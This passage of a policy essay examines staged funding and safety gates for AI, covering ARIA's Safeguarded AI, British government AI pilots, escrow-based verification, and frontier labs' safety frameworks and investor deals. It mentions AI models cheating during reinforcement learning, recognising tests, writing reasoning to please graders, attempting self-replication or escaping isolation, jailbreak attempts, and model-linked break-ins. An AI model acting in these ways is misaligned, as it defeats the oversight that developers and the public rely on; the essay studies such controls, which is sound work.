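Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, explain why investors would want to decide repeatedly whether to fund a company. They report that about 55% of venture-backed American start-ups ended at a loss, while about 6% returned more than five times the investment and produced roughly half of gross returns. At one successful venture firm, the partners' initial scores for companies had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the companies' eventual performance. If professionals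 can hardly pick winners at the start, it makes sense to treat the first payment as the price of an experiment.

This argument is harder to apply to safety because an investor can lose no more than the stake. Suppose that the unsound version of the £100 million project, if fully funded, would also do £500 million of damage to outsiders. Unless a court or regulator makes the investor pay for that damage, the investor's expected return is still −£25 million without the gate and +£38 million with it. For society as a whole, full commitment is worth −25 − 0.7 × 500 = −£375 million, while the staged project is still worth +£38 million, provided the damage can happen only after the gate. The gate is therefore worth £413 million to society but only £63 million to the investor, so an investor who could gain £70 million by skipping the test and launching early would skip it.

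The two kinds of funder also focus on different unlikely outcomes. A venture capitalist needs to keep funding strange long shots, because the returns from a few of them cover the losses on the rest. Someone running a safety gate worries about an unlikely disaster that would outweigh many ordinary successes. Both can use tranches, but an investor's habits in approving funding are a poor guide to running a safety gate.

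Companies that buy or build AI agents also stage their spending mostly for the investor's reasons. Gartner, a research firm, forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. If the forecast is even roughly right, a company has good reason to keep its first payment small, even if it ignores possible harm to outsiders. Of the three reasons, only inadequate risk controls has much to do with safety, and a project could overcome the other two and still be dangerous.

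### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

A public funder isn't trying to profit from the system it pays for, so public programmes should be a better place to look for safety gates. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research in Britain, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would check other AI systems' plans against a mathematical model of, say, an energy grid, and prove that the plans stayed within safe limits.

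In February 2025, ARIA's call for proposals *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered £14.2 million to three to six teams. Some would spend 27 months building the software for writing and checking the models, and others would spend 30 months building its user interfaces. ARIA would award the money for the full period but make a go/no-go decision on each team after 12 months. It could continue a project, change its direction, or close it if ARIA saw no viable way forward.

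At that point, the software teams have to show that they can "comprehensively" collect and define the system's requirements, and the interface teams have to identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. The gate has a date, a consequence and a description of the evidence, but no fixed threshold, so ARIA has to judge whether the teams have made enough progress. The best-known gate in this AI safety programme is therefore an ordinary project review, which seems reasonable, since a team writing proof-checking software is unlikely to hurt anyone.

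The teams were due to start in early June 2025, so the 12-month decision would fall around June 2026. The programme's current web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, explains several changes of plan but doesn't give the result of that decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether ARIA closed, redirected or expanded any of the projects.

The programme's machine-learning work, which ARIA split into two phases in April 2025, is a stronger example. Under the second call, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025), up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing full proposals. One non-profit organisation would then receive £18 million, though ARIA warned that it might fund nobody. ARIA thought the resulting tools could be dangerous if misused, so it made governance and security a central criterion for the large award, alongside technical ability. Applicants would need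 a process for deciding what to release, and security good enough to prevent the tools from spreading by accident.

This comes close to paying for safety evidence, but the evidence was only a written plan, as at the first gate of the Moral Check.

ARIA never tested the gate in its original form. In late 2025, it moved away from its planned machine-learning work because frontier AI was advancing so fast that building specialised systems to use the programme's tools looked less valuable than improving the tools. It later dropped a planned second call for applications in areas such as energy, and moved that part of the programme towards cybersecurity. It published a revised programme thesis in May 2026 and has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

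This case supports the option-value argument. When ARIA changed its mind, it had risked at most £1 million of the £19 million for machine learning. If it had awarded the other £18 million at the start, it would have had to renegotiate the grant or keep paying for a plan it no longer believed in. But no team had failed a safety test. ARIA stopped because circumstances outside the programme had changed, and it would have had the same reason to stop a programme unrelated to AI.

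ARIA also found it easier to cancel phases that had not begun than to close projects already under way. It let all the existing application projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. The cancellation instead hurt the teams that had been preparing for the second phase.

The change of direction may also have disrupted the 12-month go/no-go decision. Under ARIA's original timetable, the machine-learning group was to approve the other teams' requirements documents in May 2026, weeks before that decision, but by then ARIA had abandoned its plan for the group. Anyone designing a gate that depends on another team's approval should specify what happens if that team no longer exists.

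### Staged funding for AI in the British government

The British government adopted staged funding for its own AI projects to spend faster. It announced the change on 10 March 2025 in *Government to take a ‘test and learn’ approach with spending on AI*. Teams would build a prototype quickly, then move through increasingly large tests if early trials showed that the tool could save money and improve services. According to UKAuthority's *UK Government plans four funding streams for AI and digital projects*, the technology department had not specified how much money was available, but it planned to announce one project for each of four funding models that April.

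The UK government's *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025) sets out the reasoning. Officials collected 18 survey responses, interviewed 21 people and held workshops with 35, and concluded that the usual business case demanded forecasts of costs and benefits that nobody could honestly make for a new AI tool. Under the staged model, a team submits a shorter and more hypothetical case, receives some money, and demonstrates its progress at regular showcases. The government provides more money if the work is moving towards the intended outcome, and otherwise stops the funding and uses it elsewhere.

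So the stages replace some of the scrutiny that would otherwise happen at the start. That may well be worthwhile for a tool that summarises documents, but a department could adopt staged funding and end up with less control than before. Regular showcases also encourage the rehearsed presentations that Cooper and Zhao complain about. The review uses the phrase "earned autonomy" in its model for services already in use, but there it refers to teams that earn lighter scrutiny by delivering results, not to the autonomy of the software.

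The review cites governments that had already tried something similar. Estonia has linked the release of digital funding to demonstrated value since 2022, with a dedicated assurance team in its central digital office. New South Wales pays in smaller increments as projects progress, and also funds lasting teams instead of temporary projects. That combination could help a safety gate work, because people are less likely to resist stopping a product if they will still have jobs afterwards.

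The British pilots began in September 2025, according to the UK government's *Changing how we fund digital work*, although the review had promised the first projects for April to June that year. The pilots cover three of the four models and involve the technology department, the NHS and the tax authority. Officials planned to gather evidence in December 2026 and refine the models in March 2027. They describe the December exercise as drawing together evidence of the benefits and building confidence in the approach, with little allowance for finding that it failed.

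The best evidence on how the method works comes from GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions using official guidance and that the government named as its model for staged funding. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service, which built the chatbot, describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people used a revised version in an app for four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and the safeguards blocked all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving harmful or inappropriate answers.

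By the method used for the refund agent, 508 failed attacks put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 0.6%, or one in 170. This bound assumes that attempts are independent and that future attackers will be no more skilled than the people in the pilots, many of whom were probably just trying their luck. Before release, the developers also arranged specialist testing with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. They then opened the chatbot to all app users on 26 March 2026 without publicity. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), they watched it handle more than 15,000 questions before the official launch on 14 May.

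This is a careful sequence, and a company could reasonably copy it. However, neither account gives the accuracy or the number of successful attacks that would have stopped the launch. The chatbot also only answers questions. The Government Digital Service is still experimenting with agents that would complete tasks for people, and 90% accuracy would be far less acceptable in a system that files a tax return than in one that links to the guidance.

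Officials have shown that they can stop AI projects. The Government Digital Service promised in *The Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2025) to halt underperforming projects quickly. By May 2026 the technology department had closed four pilots, including Redbox, which helped civil servants prepare briefings, and Medguard, which supported pharmacists. The minister, quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), said that newer, widely available products had overtaken several of the tools and that the teams had more urgent work. He did not mention a failed safety test, and the closures do not appear to have been made under the staged-funding scheme. Like ARIA, the department had made small commitments and found it fairly easy to change course for reasons unrelated to safety.

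The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that moving successful pilots to full use was slow and took a lot of resources, partly because teams had trouble showing value early on. Officials now prefer a smaller number of large projects. This could weaken the case for staging if it means larger first commitments, although they could still divide a large project's funding into tranches.

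Since 1 April 2026, under the UK government's *Digital Assurance Playbook* (2026), departments approve most of their own digital spending. The centre gets involved only when a project exceeds the department's spending limit or the Treasury considers it novel, contentious or likely to have wider repercussions. An autonomous agent might count as novel. If it doesn't, the department that wants the agent will also decide whether to pay for the next stage. The playbook recommends independent assurance within each department, but the centre no longer requires a favourable assessment before the department can spend the money.

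### Releasing the money automatically

Donors to AI safety research pay for work they can't easily inspect, and applicants have a reason to describe ordinary research as safety research. One proposal would automate the decision to pay. A neutral party would hold the donor's money in escrow until a laboratory's machines produced proof that the laboratory was keeping its promises.

Under the scheme, each chip would have a unique identity and sensors, and the auditors would compare the reported activity with the electricity the site consumed, to catch hidden computing. The laboratory would then submit a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data. A separate program would monitor the model for forbidden acts, such as trying to copy itself. This program would run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a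 processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. If any check failed, payments would stop within milliseconds.

Software could verify a fair amount of this. It could confirm that a particular version of a model got a particular score on a particular test, that nobody had edited the log since, or that the retailer's payment system had refused a $51 refund. It would check facts like these faster than a grant officer and would be harder to sway.

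But a proof covers only the data it is given. A laboratory could prove the activity of 10,000 registered chips while renting another 1,000 in a different country, and the electricity meter at the first site would show nothing unusual. The rules also need interpretation. Engineers routinely copy model files to backup servers, so somebody has to decide in advance which copies count as self-replication. No program can settle whether the test was hard enough, whether the research was good or whether a missed condition deserves a waiver, so ARIA's criterion of "comprehensively" defined requirements would not work as an automatic trigger.

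False alarms would be a practical problem. Suppose the system checks a laboratory once a minute and wrongly reports a breach once in 100,000 checks. It would make 43,200 checks in a 30-day month, so a blameless laboratory would have about a 35% chance of losing its funding at least once that month. Stopping a grant within milliseconds also gains the donor very little, since a laboratory with savings can carry on without it.

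The proposal also rests on a mistake about where the money goes. AI safety donors mostly support academics, non-profits and small research teams, while the frontier laboratories pay for safety work themselves. Freezing a grant to a university group would not slow the training of a frontier model. Verified records of computing would probably be more useful to a regulator, who could demand them from every large developer, including those that did not want a grant.

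A more modest version would suit the refund agent. Software could check the refund limits, the logs and the off switch every day and freeze the next instalment as soon as one failed. The software could not release the money by itself, because passing gate 3 also depends on whether the planted bad proposals were realistic enough to fool a tired clerk. The heads of finance and security would then have, say, two working days to confirm or lift a freeze, and would have to record their reasons either way.

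## The case for gating training and release instead of money

Frontier laboratories' safety frameworks set conditions on what a laboratory may do with a model, such as training it further, letting employees use it or releasing it to customers. They generally set no conditions on how much money the laboratory may raise or spend.

### Why the gate goes on the act

A laboratory commits money to chips and data centres years before it knows what the models trained on them will be able to do. By the time a test gives a worrying result, the laboratory has already spent or promised much of the money. If an investor withholds funding because a planned training run looks risky, a laboratory with paying customers can fund the run from its sales and cut something else, perhaps safety research. A rule about the training run avoids this problem because it applies however the run is funded. It can also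 distinguish between training a dangerous model and running the tests that reveal the danger, which a spending rule can't do because both could use the same chips.

Harm comes from particular acts, and some, like the Hugging Face break-in, happen long before release. When OpenAI explained in August 2026 why it had slowed down, it wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

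OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, internal deployment (employees use it for practical work) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. During research, when nobody yet knows how well the model behaves, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment (its tendency to act as the developers intend) and on controls in the surrounding software. OpenAI expands a model's access much as the refund agent's permissions grow, but it ties no funding to each step.

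### If-then commitments

These frameworks grew out of if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank.

Karnofsky gives the example of an AI model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons and so greatly increase the number of people able to make them. His "tripwire" for this threat is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

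If a model has that capability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. Both safeguards are necessary because training a model to refuse dangerous requests isn't enough. Users can sometimes get around the refusals with a "jailbreak", a pattern of dialogue that makes the model break its rules. Anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can remove the refusals altogether.

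A developer that can't provide both safeguards should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky thinks this would probably mean pausing development earlier, when there are warning signs that a model is approaching the tripwire.

People who think dangerous AI is decades away can make the same promise as people who expect it next year, because they only have to agree on what to do if it arrives. When Karnofsky wrote, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by the 2025 AI summit in France. He thought the best models of the time probably lacked the tripwire capability, so making the promise still required fairly little sacrifice.

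### Anthropic's policy and the pledge it dropped

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

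Anthropic (2026) explained the change in an announcement the same day. It had found its capability levels much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It had also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

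Anthropic also found that governments were acting slowly and that one company might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, calls security against top-priority operations by the most capable hacking organisations "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, describes a collective action problem in which restraint by one company helps little unless others join in. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do its safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing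 ahead".

The current policy promises a delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling is a demanding standard because Anthropic measures progress in multiples. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

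The first promise applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

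Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is probably when a company will be most tempted to skip a gate. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but outsiders can't predict from this what it would do.

The policy assigns the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy. They judge the evidence in a Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors create anyway, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve the report. The policy's threshold, a "strong argument", is vaguer than the refund agent's threshold of 25 errors in 5,000 drafts.

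Anthropic's board can also change the policy if the same two officers propose the change and the board consults the trust first. The refund agent's developer cannot change gate 3 on its own, because the gate is in a contract with the retailer. This is an advantage of outside funding, and it would apply equally to a gate on training or release.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people could easily have thought the old policy required Anthropic to pause unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for this impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told them it did more than a dozen times. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI labs' safety promises worthless.

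The critics have a point, since a pledge that Anthropic drops as it approaches the difficult levels gives outsiders little protection. In Anthropic's defence, GovAI notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic also changed the rule openly instead of quietly ignoring it.

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that it grades in public but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal of becoming at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported reaching the goal on 6 October 2026. The goal seems to have improved the company's testing, but it wasn't a gate, because missing it would not have stopped any training or release.

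*Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the October roadmap also includes plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps two explicit thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A system at the High threshold could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A system at the Critical threshold could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards while developing it, whether or not it plans a release.

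Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was treating an unreleased model called Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity. According to the technology commentator Goryachev, a model at that level can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. OpenAI moved Astra into isolated testing environments and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. A gate on release alone would not have affected this internal work. The finding was preliminary, but acting on it early was sensible because wrongly clearing a dangerous model could do a lot of damage.

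Less than two weeks later, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In May, OpenAI (2026) had still called the existing version the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A company may have good reasons to rewrite a gate just after a model reaches it, because that is when it learns what the gate missed, but that is also when it has the most to gain from making the gate easier to pass.

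### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a gate within training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well on the tasks a model attempts, so the model can learn to cheat if cheating scores well.

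Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. In alignment training, developers should clean up the training data and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further work. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, the model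 might learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader, which would make the reasoning less useful for detecting bad intentions.

OpenAI recommends testing containment by using saved copies of the model from the training run to attack the isolation around it. It also recommends keeping tamper-proof records of what the agents did. It says developers also need a live monitoring system that catches nearly all misaligned actions, alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run before it causes harm.

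*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a safety case for frontier AI is typically an argument that the model is incapable of causing a given harm, that controls would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. OpenAI's guidelines focus on controls and the model's behaviour. This focus seems right, because after the summer's break-ins a laboratory would struggle to argue that its strongest models are incapable of serious harm.

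OpenAI also proposes that several senior managers review each safety case, any of whom could veto the run. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the reviewers would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for the run would be accountable for the safety case and for responding to incidents, and both would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically.

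### A gate on a computing budget

Suppose a laboratory reserves 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, worth about $43 million at $2 per chip-hour. The laboratory could release 10% of the hours after approving the initial safety case, 30% after a first review of the partly trained model, and the remaining 60% after a second review. These figures only illustrate how a laboratory could release computing time in tranches under OpenAI's proposal.

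At the first review, the managers could ask whether the model had begun to cheat more often, whether it could escape its test environment when told to try, and how many planted bad actions the monitoring system had caught. If they refused to continue, the model would get no more training, though the laboratory would save little money because it would already have paid for the chips. The software that assigns jobs to chips could enforce the decision by rejecting any run without the required approvals.

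Giving each reviewer a veto makes a false pass less likely. If each of three reviewers has an 80% chance of noticing a serious fault, and they judge independently, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Under majority voting, the run would continue whenever at least two missed the fault, about 10% of the time. Real reviewers are less independent than this, because they read the same documents and the head of research probably wants the run to succeed. Three vetoes are no better than one at catching a fault that falls in a blind spot all the reviewers share.

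The gate also needs a rule about where the chips may go after a veto. Otherwise, the laboratory could move them to an equally dangerous project. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a laboratory could follow them while using the chips for other kinds of training.

Internal use needs its own gate, particularly when a new model will help build the next one. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones. This leaves time for tests, but a waiting period alone doesn't specify what result the tests must produce.

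### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025. They based 65 weighted criteria on established practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. They scored every company on every criterion, giving a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

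Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the difficulty of the problem does not fully explain the low scores. The gap was largest for governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median was 20%.

Most frameworks were vague about when a company would stop. Stelling and colleagues say a framework should commit the company to pausing development or deployment if it can't achieve the required controls. But most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause, and didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

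The scores measure written commitments, so a cautious company with a short document could score badly. Assigning them also required subjective judgement. The assessment came before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge and before OpenAI proposed vetoes over training runs, so both companies' scores are out of date, with Anthropic's probably too high and OpenAI's probably too low.

Vague wording may also protect developers from fines. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, according to Stelling and colleagues, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that promises only to "consider" a pause would be hard to fine for continuing.

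### Money waiting behind the gate

The main objection to this approach is that it doesn't limit spending, so the financial pressure to pass the gate grows. Suppose the reviewers stop the 10,000-chip run for four weeks. The idle chips cost $13 million. If the finished model would have brought in $50 million a week, the delay also postpones $200 million in sales. The managers with a veto know these numbers, and a possible $1 million fine is tiny by comparison. Under staged funding, the laboratory would have committed less money by this point, and a stop would have been easier to accept.

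The pressure can also come from shareholders. Scripps News reports that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading, before its value settled at around $1.3 trillion. Investors who bought at those prices expect rapid growth, and a capability threshold in a safety framework will not change that.

The laboratories can reply that a delay lets them move computing power and staff to safety work. OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement-learning run in August and meanwhile ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess its models' behavior and check its safeguards. It was also devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

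In November, Anthropic used a six-week delay to its next training run to move technical employees to safety, security and alignment work. It had already reassigned "dozens" of people and announced that more than 100 others would follow, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

This does little to reduce the financial pressure. If the laboratory in the example found good uses for three-quarters of its idle chips, it would recover about $10 million of the $213 million at stake, or less than 5%. The better argument is that the work could produce the evidence needed to pass the gate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about these risks. He says that current models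 offer far more to study and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

Moving chips and engineers also slows other projects, by an amount that depends on the proportion moved. If a laboratory doubles its total computing power but increases the amount for safety by only 50%, the safety teams have more chips but their share of the total falls by a quarter. The staff numbers are hard to interpret for the same reason. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, so 100 is probably no more than a few per cent of the workforce, though it could be a much larger share of the researchers who train new models.

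A laboratory could make the reply more convincing by committing in advance to give safety work a minimum share of the chips freed by a veto, for example half, until the run resumes. Embedded evaluators, the outside assessors whom Anthropic has begun to admit, could check that commitment against records of how each chip was used.

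## The case for tying money to commercial and capability milestones

The companies that finance frontier laboratories already pay in stages. Their published conditions concern stock market listings, corporate structure, technical progress and chip deliveries, and none requires a safety test.

### Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI

On 27 February 2026, Amazon agreed to buy $50 billion of shares in OpenAI. The first $15 billion was due on 31 March, subject to ordinary closing conditions. A separate contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), covers the other $35 billion.

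Under that contract, Amazon would have to buy all the remaining shares if OpenAI gave notice that it was about to list on the stock market, or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. The second event would give Amazon five business days to pay. The companies blacked out its definition in the public copy. The obligation would lapse if neither event happened by the end of 2028, or if the two companies ended their agreement to offer services based on OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud.

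The hidden milestone may have been artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that works at a human level. The Information reported this possibility in February, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) also describes the alternative to a listing as a technological milestone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His remark was about deals that end at AGI, so it doesn't rule out a payment triggered by AGI, though GeekWire took it as a sign that the contract had no AGI clause.

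Amazon didn't wait for either event. It paid $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second, and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June but by 31 July, the day it disclosed the payments. PYMNTS notes that OpenAI had not gone public and that Amazon gave no reason for paying. According to 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, the Financial Times reported that neither trigger had been met.

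Amazon probably didn't have to waive or change either trigger, because the contract also let it buy any portion of the shares whenever it liked. The triggers determined when Amazon had to pay, not when it was allowed to. The two-part payment fits this reading, since a trigger would normally have required Amazon to buy everything that remained at once. (The contract makes an exception if the law temporarily blocks part of the purchase.)

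A commercial obstacle seems to have mattered more. According to 张, the Financial Times' sources said Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had considered legal action over OpenAI's partnership with Amazon. Amazon's contract with OpenAI contained several other closing conditions, some of them redacted, and Amazon may have waived one.

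A safety gate stops a funder from paying until the evidence is good enough, whereas the triggers for the $35 billion commitment would have required Amazon to pay even if it had changed its mind. Amazon guaranteed its subsidiary's payment for the shares, and OpenAI could have asked a court to enforce the purchase.

The last of Amazon's money reached OpenAI in the final week of July, less than two weeks after OpenAI detected suspicious activity linked to its models' break-in at Hugging Face. No published term required Amazon to consider the incident before paying, and no public record shows whether it did.

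### SoftBank, Nvidia and Anthropic

In spring 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October, and SoftBank finished paying in December.

This condition was indirectly connected to safety. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the restructuring, and both set terms. The California Attorney General (2025) required OpenAI's non-profit parent to approve any change to the company's stated mission. Delaware's attorney general announced that the non-profit's safety committee would be able to halt a model's release. SoftBank's full payment therefore depended on OpenAI accepting a safety committee, but not on the committee's findings.

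SoftBank and Nvidia each agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's February 2026 round. IFR (2026) describes Nvidia's investment as part of a deal in which OpenAI committed to buy more Nvidia chips. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI had announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in steps, as each gigawatt of its systems came into service. According to *OpenAI Secures $110 Billion From Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank* (Particle.news, a news aggregator), the 2026 deal replaced that non-binding plan with the $30 billion stake and about five gigawatts of capacity.

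Bloomberg reported on 1 April that OpenAI had completed the round at $122 billion. That total included $50 billion from Amazon, which had paid only $15 billion of it.

Amazon's financing of Anthropic is the clearest case of funding tied to computing capacity. Amazon (2026) disclosed in its first-quarter report that it had agreed to provide up to $20 billion, none of it available at the start. More of the money becomes available each time Amazon reaches a milestone for delivering computing capacity to Anthropic, which can then draw it whenever it chooses in exchange for notes or shares. The arrangement expires 30 months after a stock market listing or similar event. If that period began with Anthropic's listing in November 2026, it would end in May 2029.

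By 31 July, Amazon had paid Anthropic $18 billion of a possible $33 billion, counting its earlier investments. That included $10 billion of non-voting shares bought in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. Amazon had already announced half of this purchase. The other half probably came from an option to join Anthropic's later funding rounds. If so, the $20 billion facility would fall to $15 billion.

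| Investment | Sum | Trigger | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and partners in OpenAI, 2025 | Up to $40 billion | Half depended on OpenAI's restructuring | Deadline: end of 2025 | OpenAI restructured in October; SoftBank finished paying in December |
| Nvidia in OpenAI, 2025 plan | Up to $100 billion | Each gigawatt of Nvidia systems in service | Letter of intent: September 2025 | Never binding; a $30 billion investment replaced it |
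| Amazon in OpenAI, first part | $15 billion | Fixed date | Due 31 March 2026 | Amazon paid |
| Amazon in OpenAI, second part | $35 billion | Listing, undisclosed milestone or Amazon's own choice | Expiry: 31 December 2028 | Amazon paid by 31 July 2026, reportedly with neither event having happened |
| SoftBank in OpenAI, 2026 | $30 billion | No milestone reported | Announced 27 February 2026 | Part of the round that closed by 1 April |
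| Nvidia in OpenAI, 2026 | $30 billion | Linked to OpenAI's chip purchases | Announced 27 February 2026 | Part of the round that closed by 1 April |
| Amazon in Anthropic, 2026 facility | Up to $20 billion | Amazon's deliveries of computing capacity | Expiry: 30 months after a listing or similar event | Probably reduced to $15 billion, all still unpaid on 31 July 2026 |

The redacted passages in Amazon's contract with OpenAI could contain a safety condition. If they do, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met it.

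### Delivered chips and working safeguards

A capacity milestone only counts the power and chips that are ready for use. This makes it different from an infrastructure checkpoint, though the two can look alike because both involve inspecting equipment. A data centre could reach its full gigawatt even if its agents were not isolated, nobody read the logs, the off switch did not work, or nobody on duty knew how to shut the agents down.

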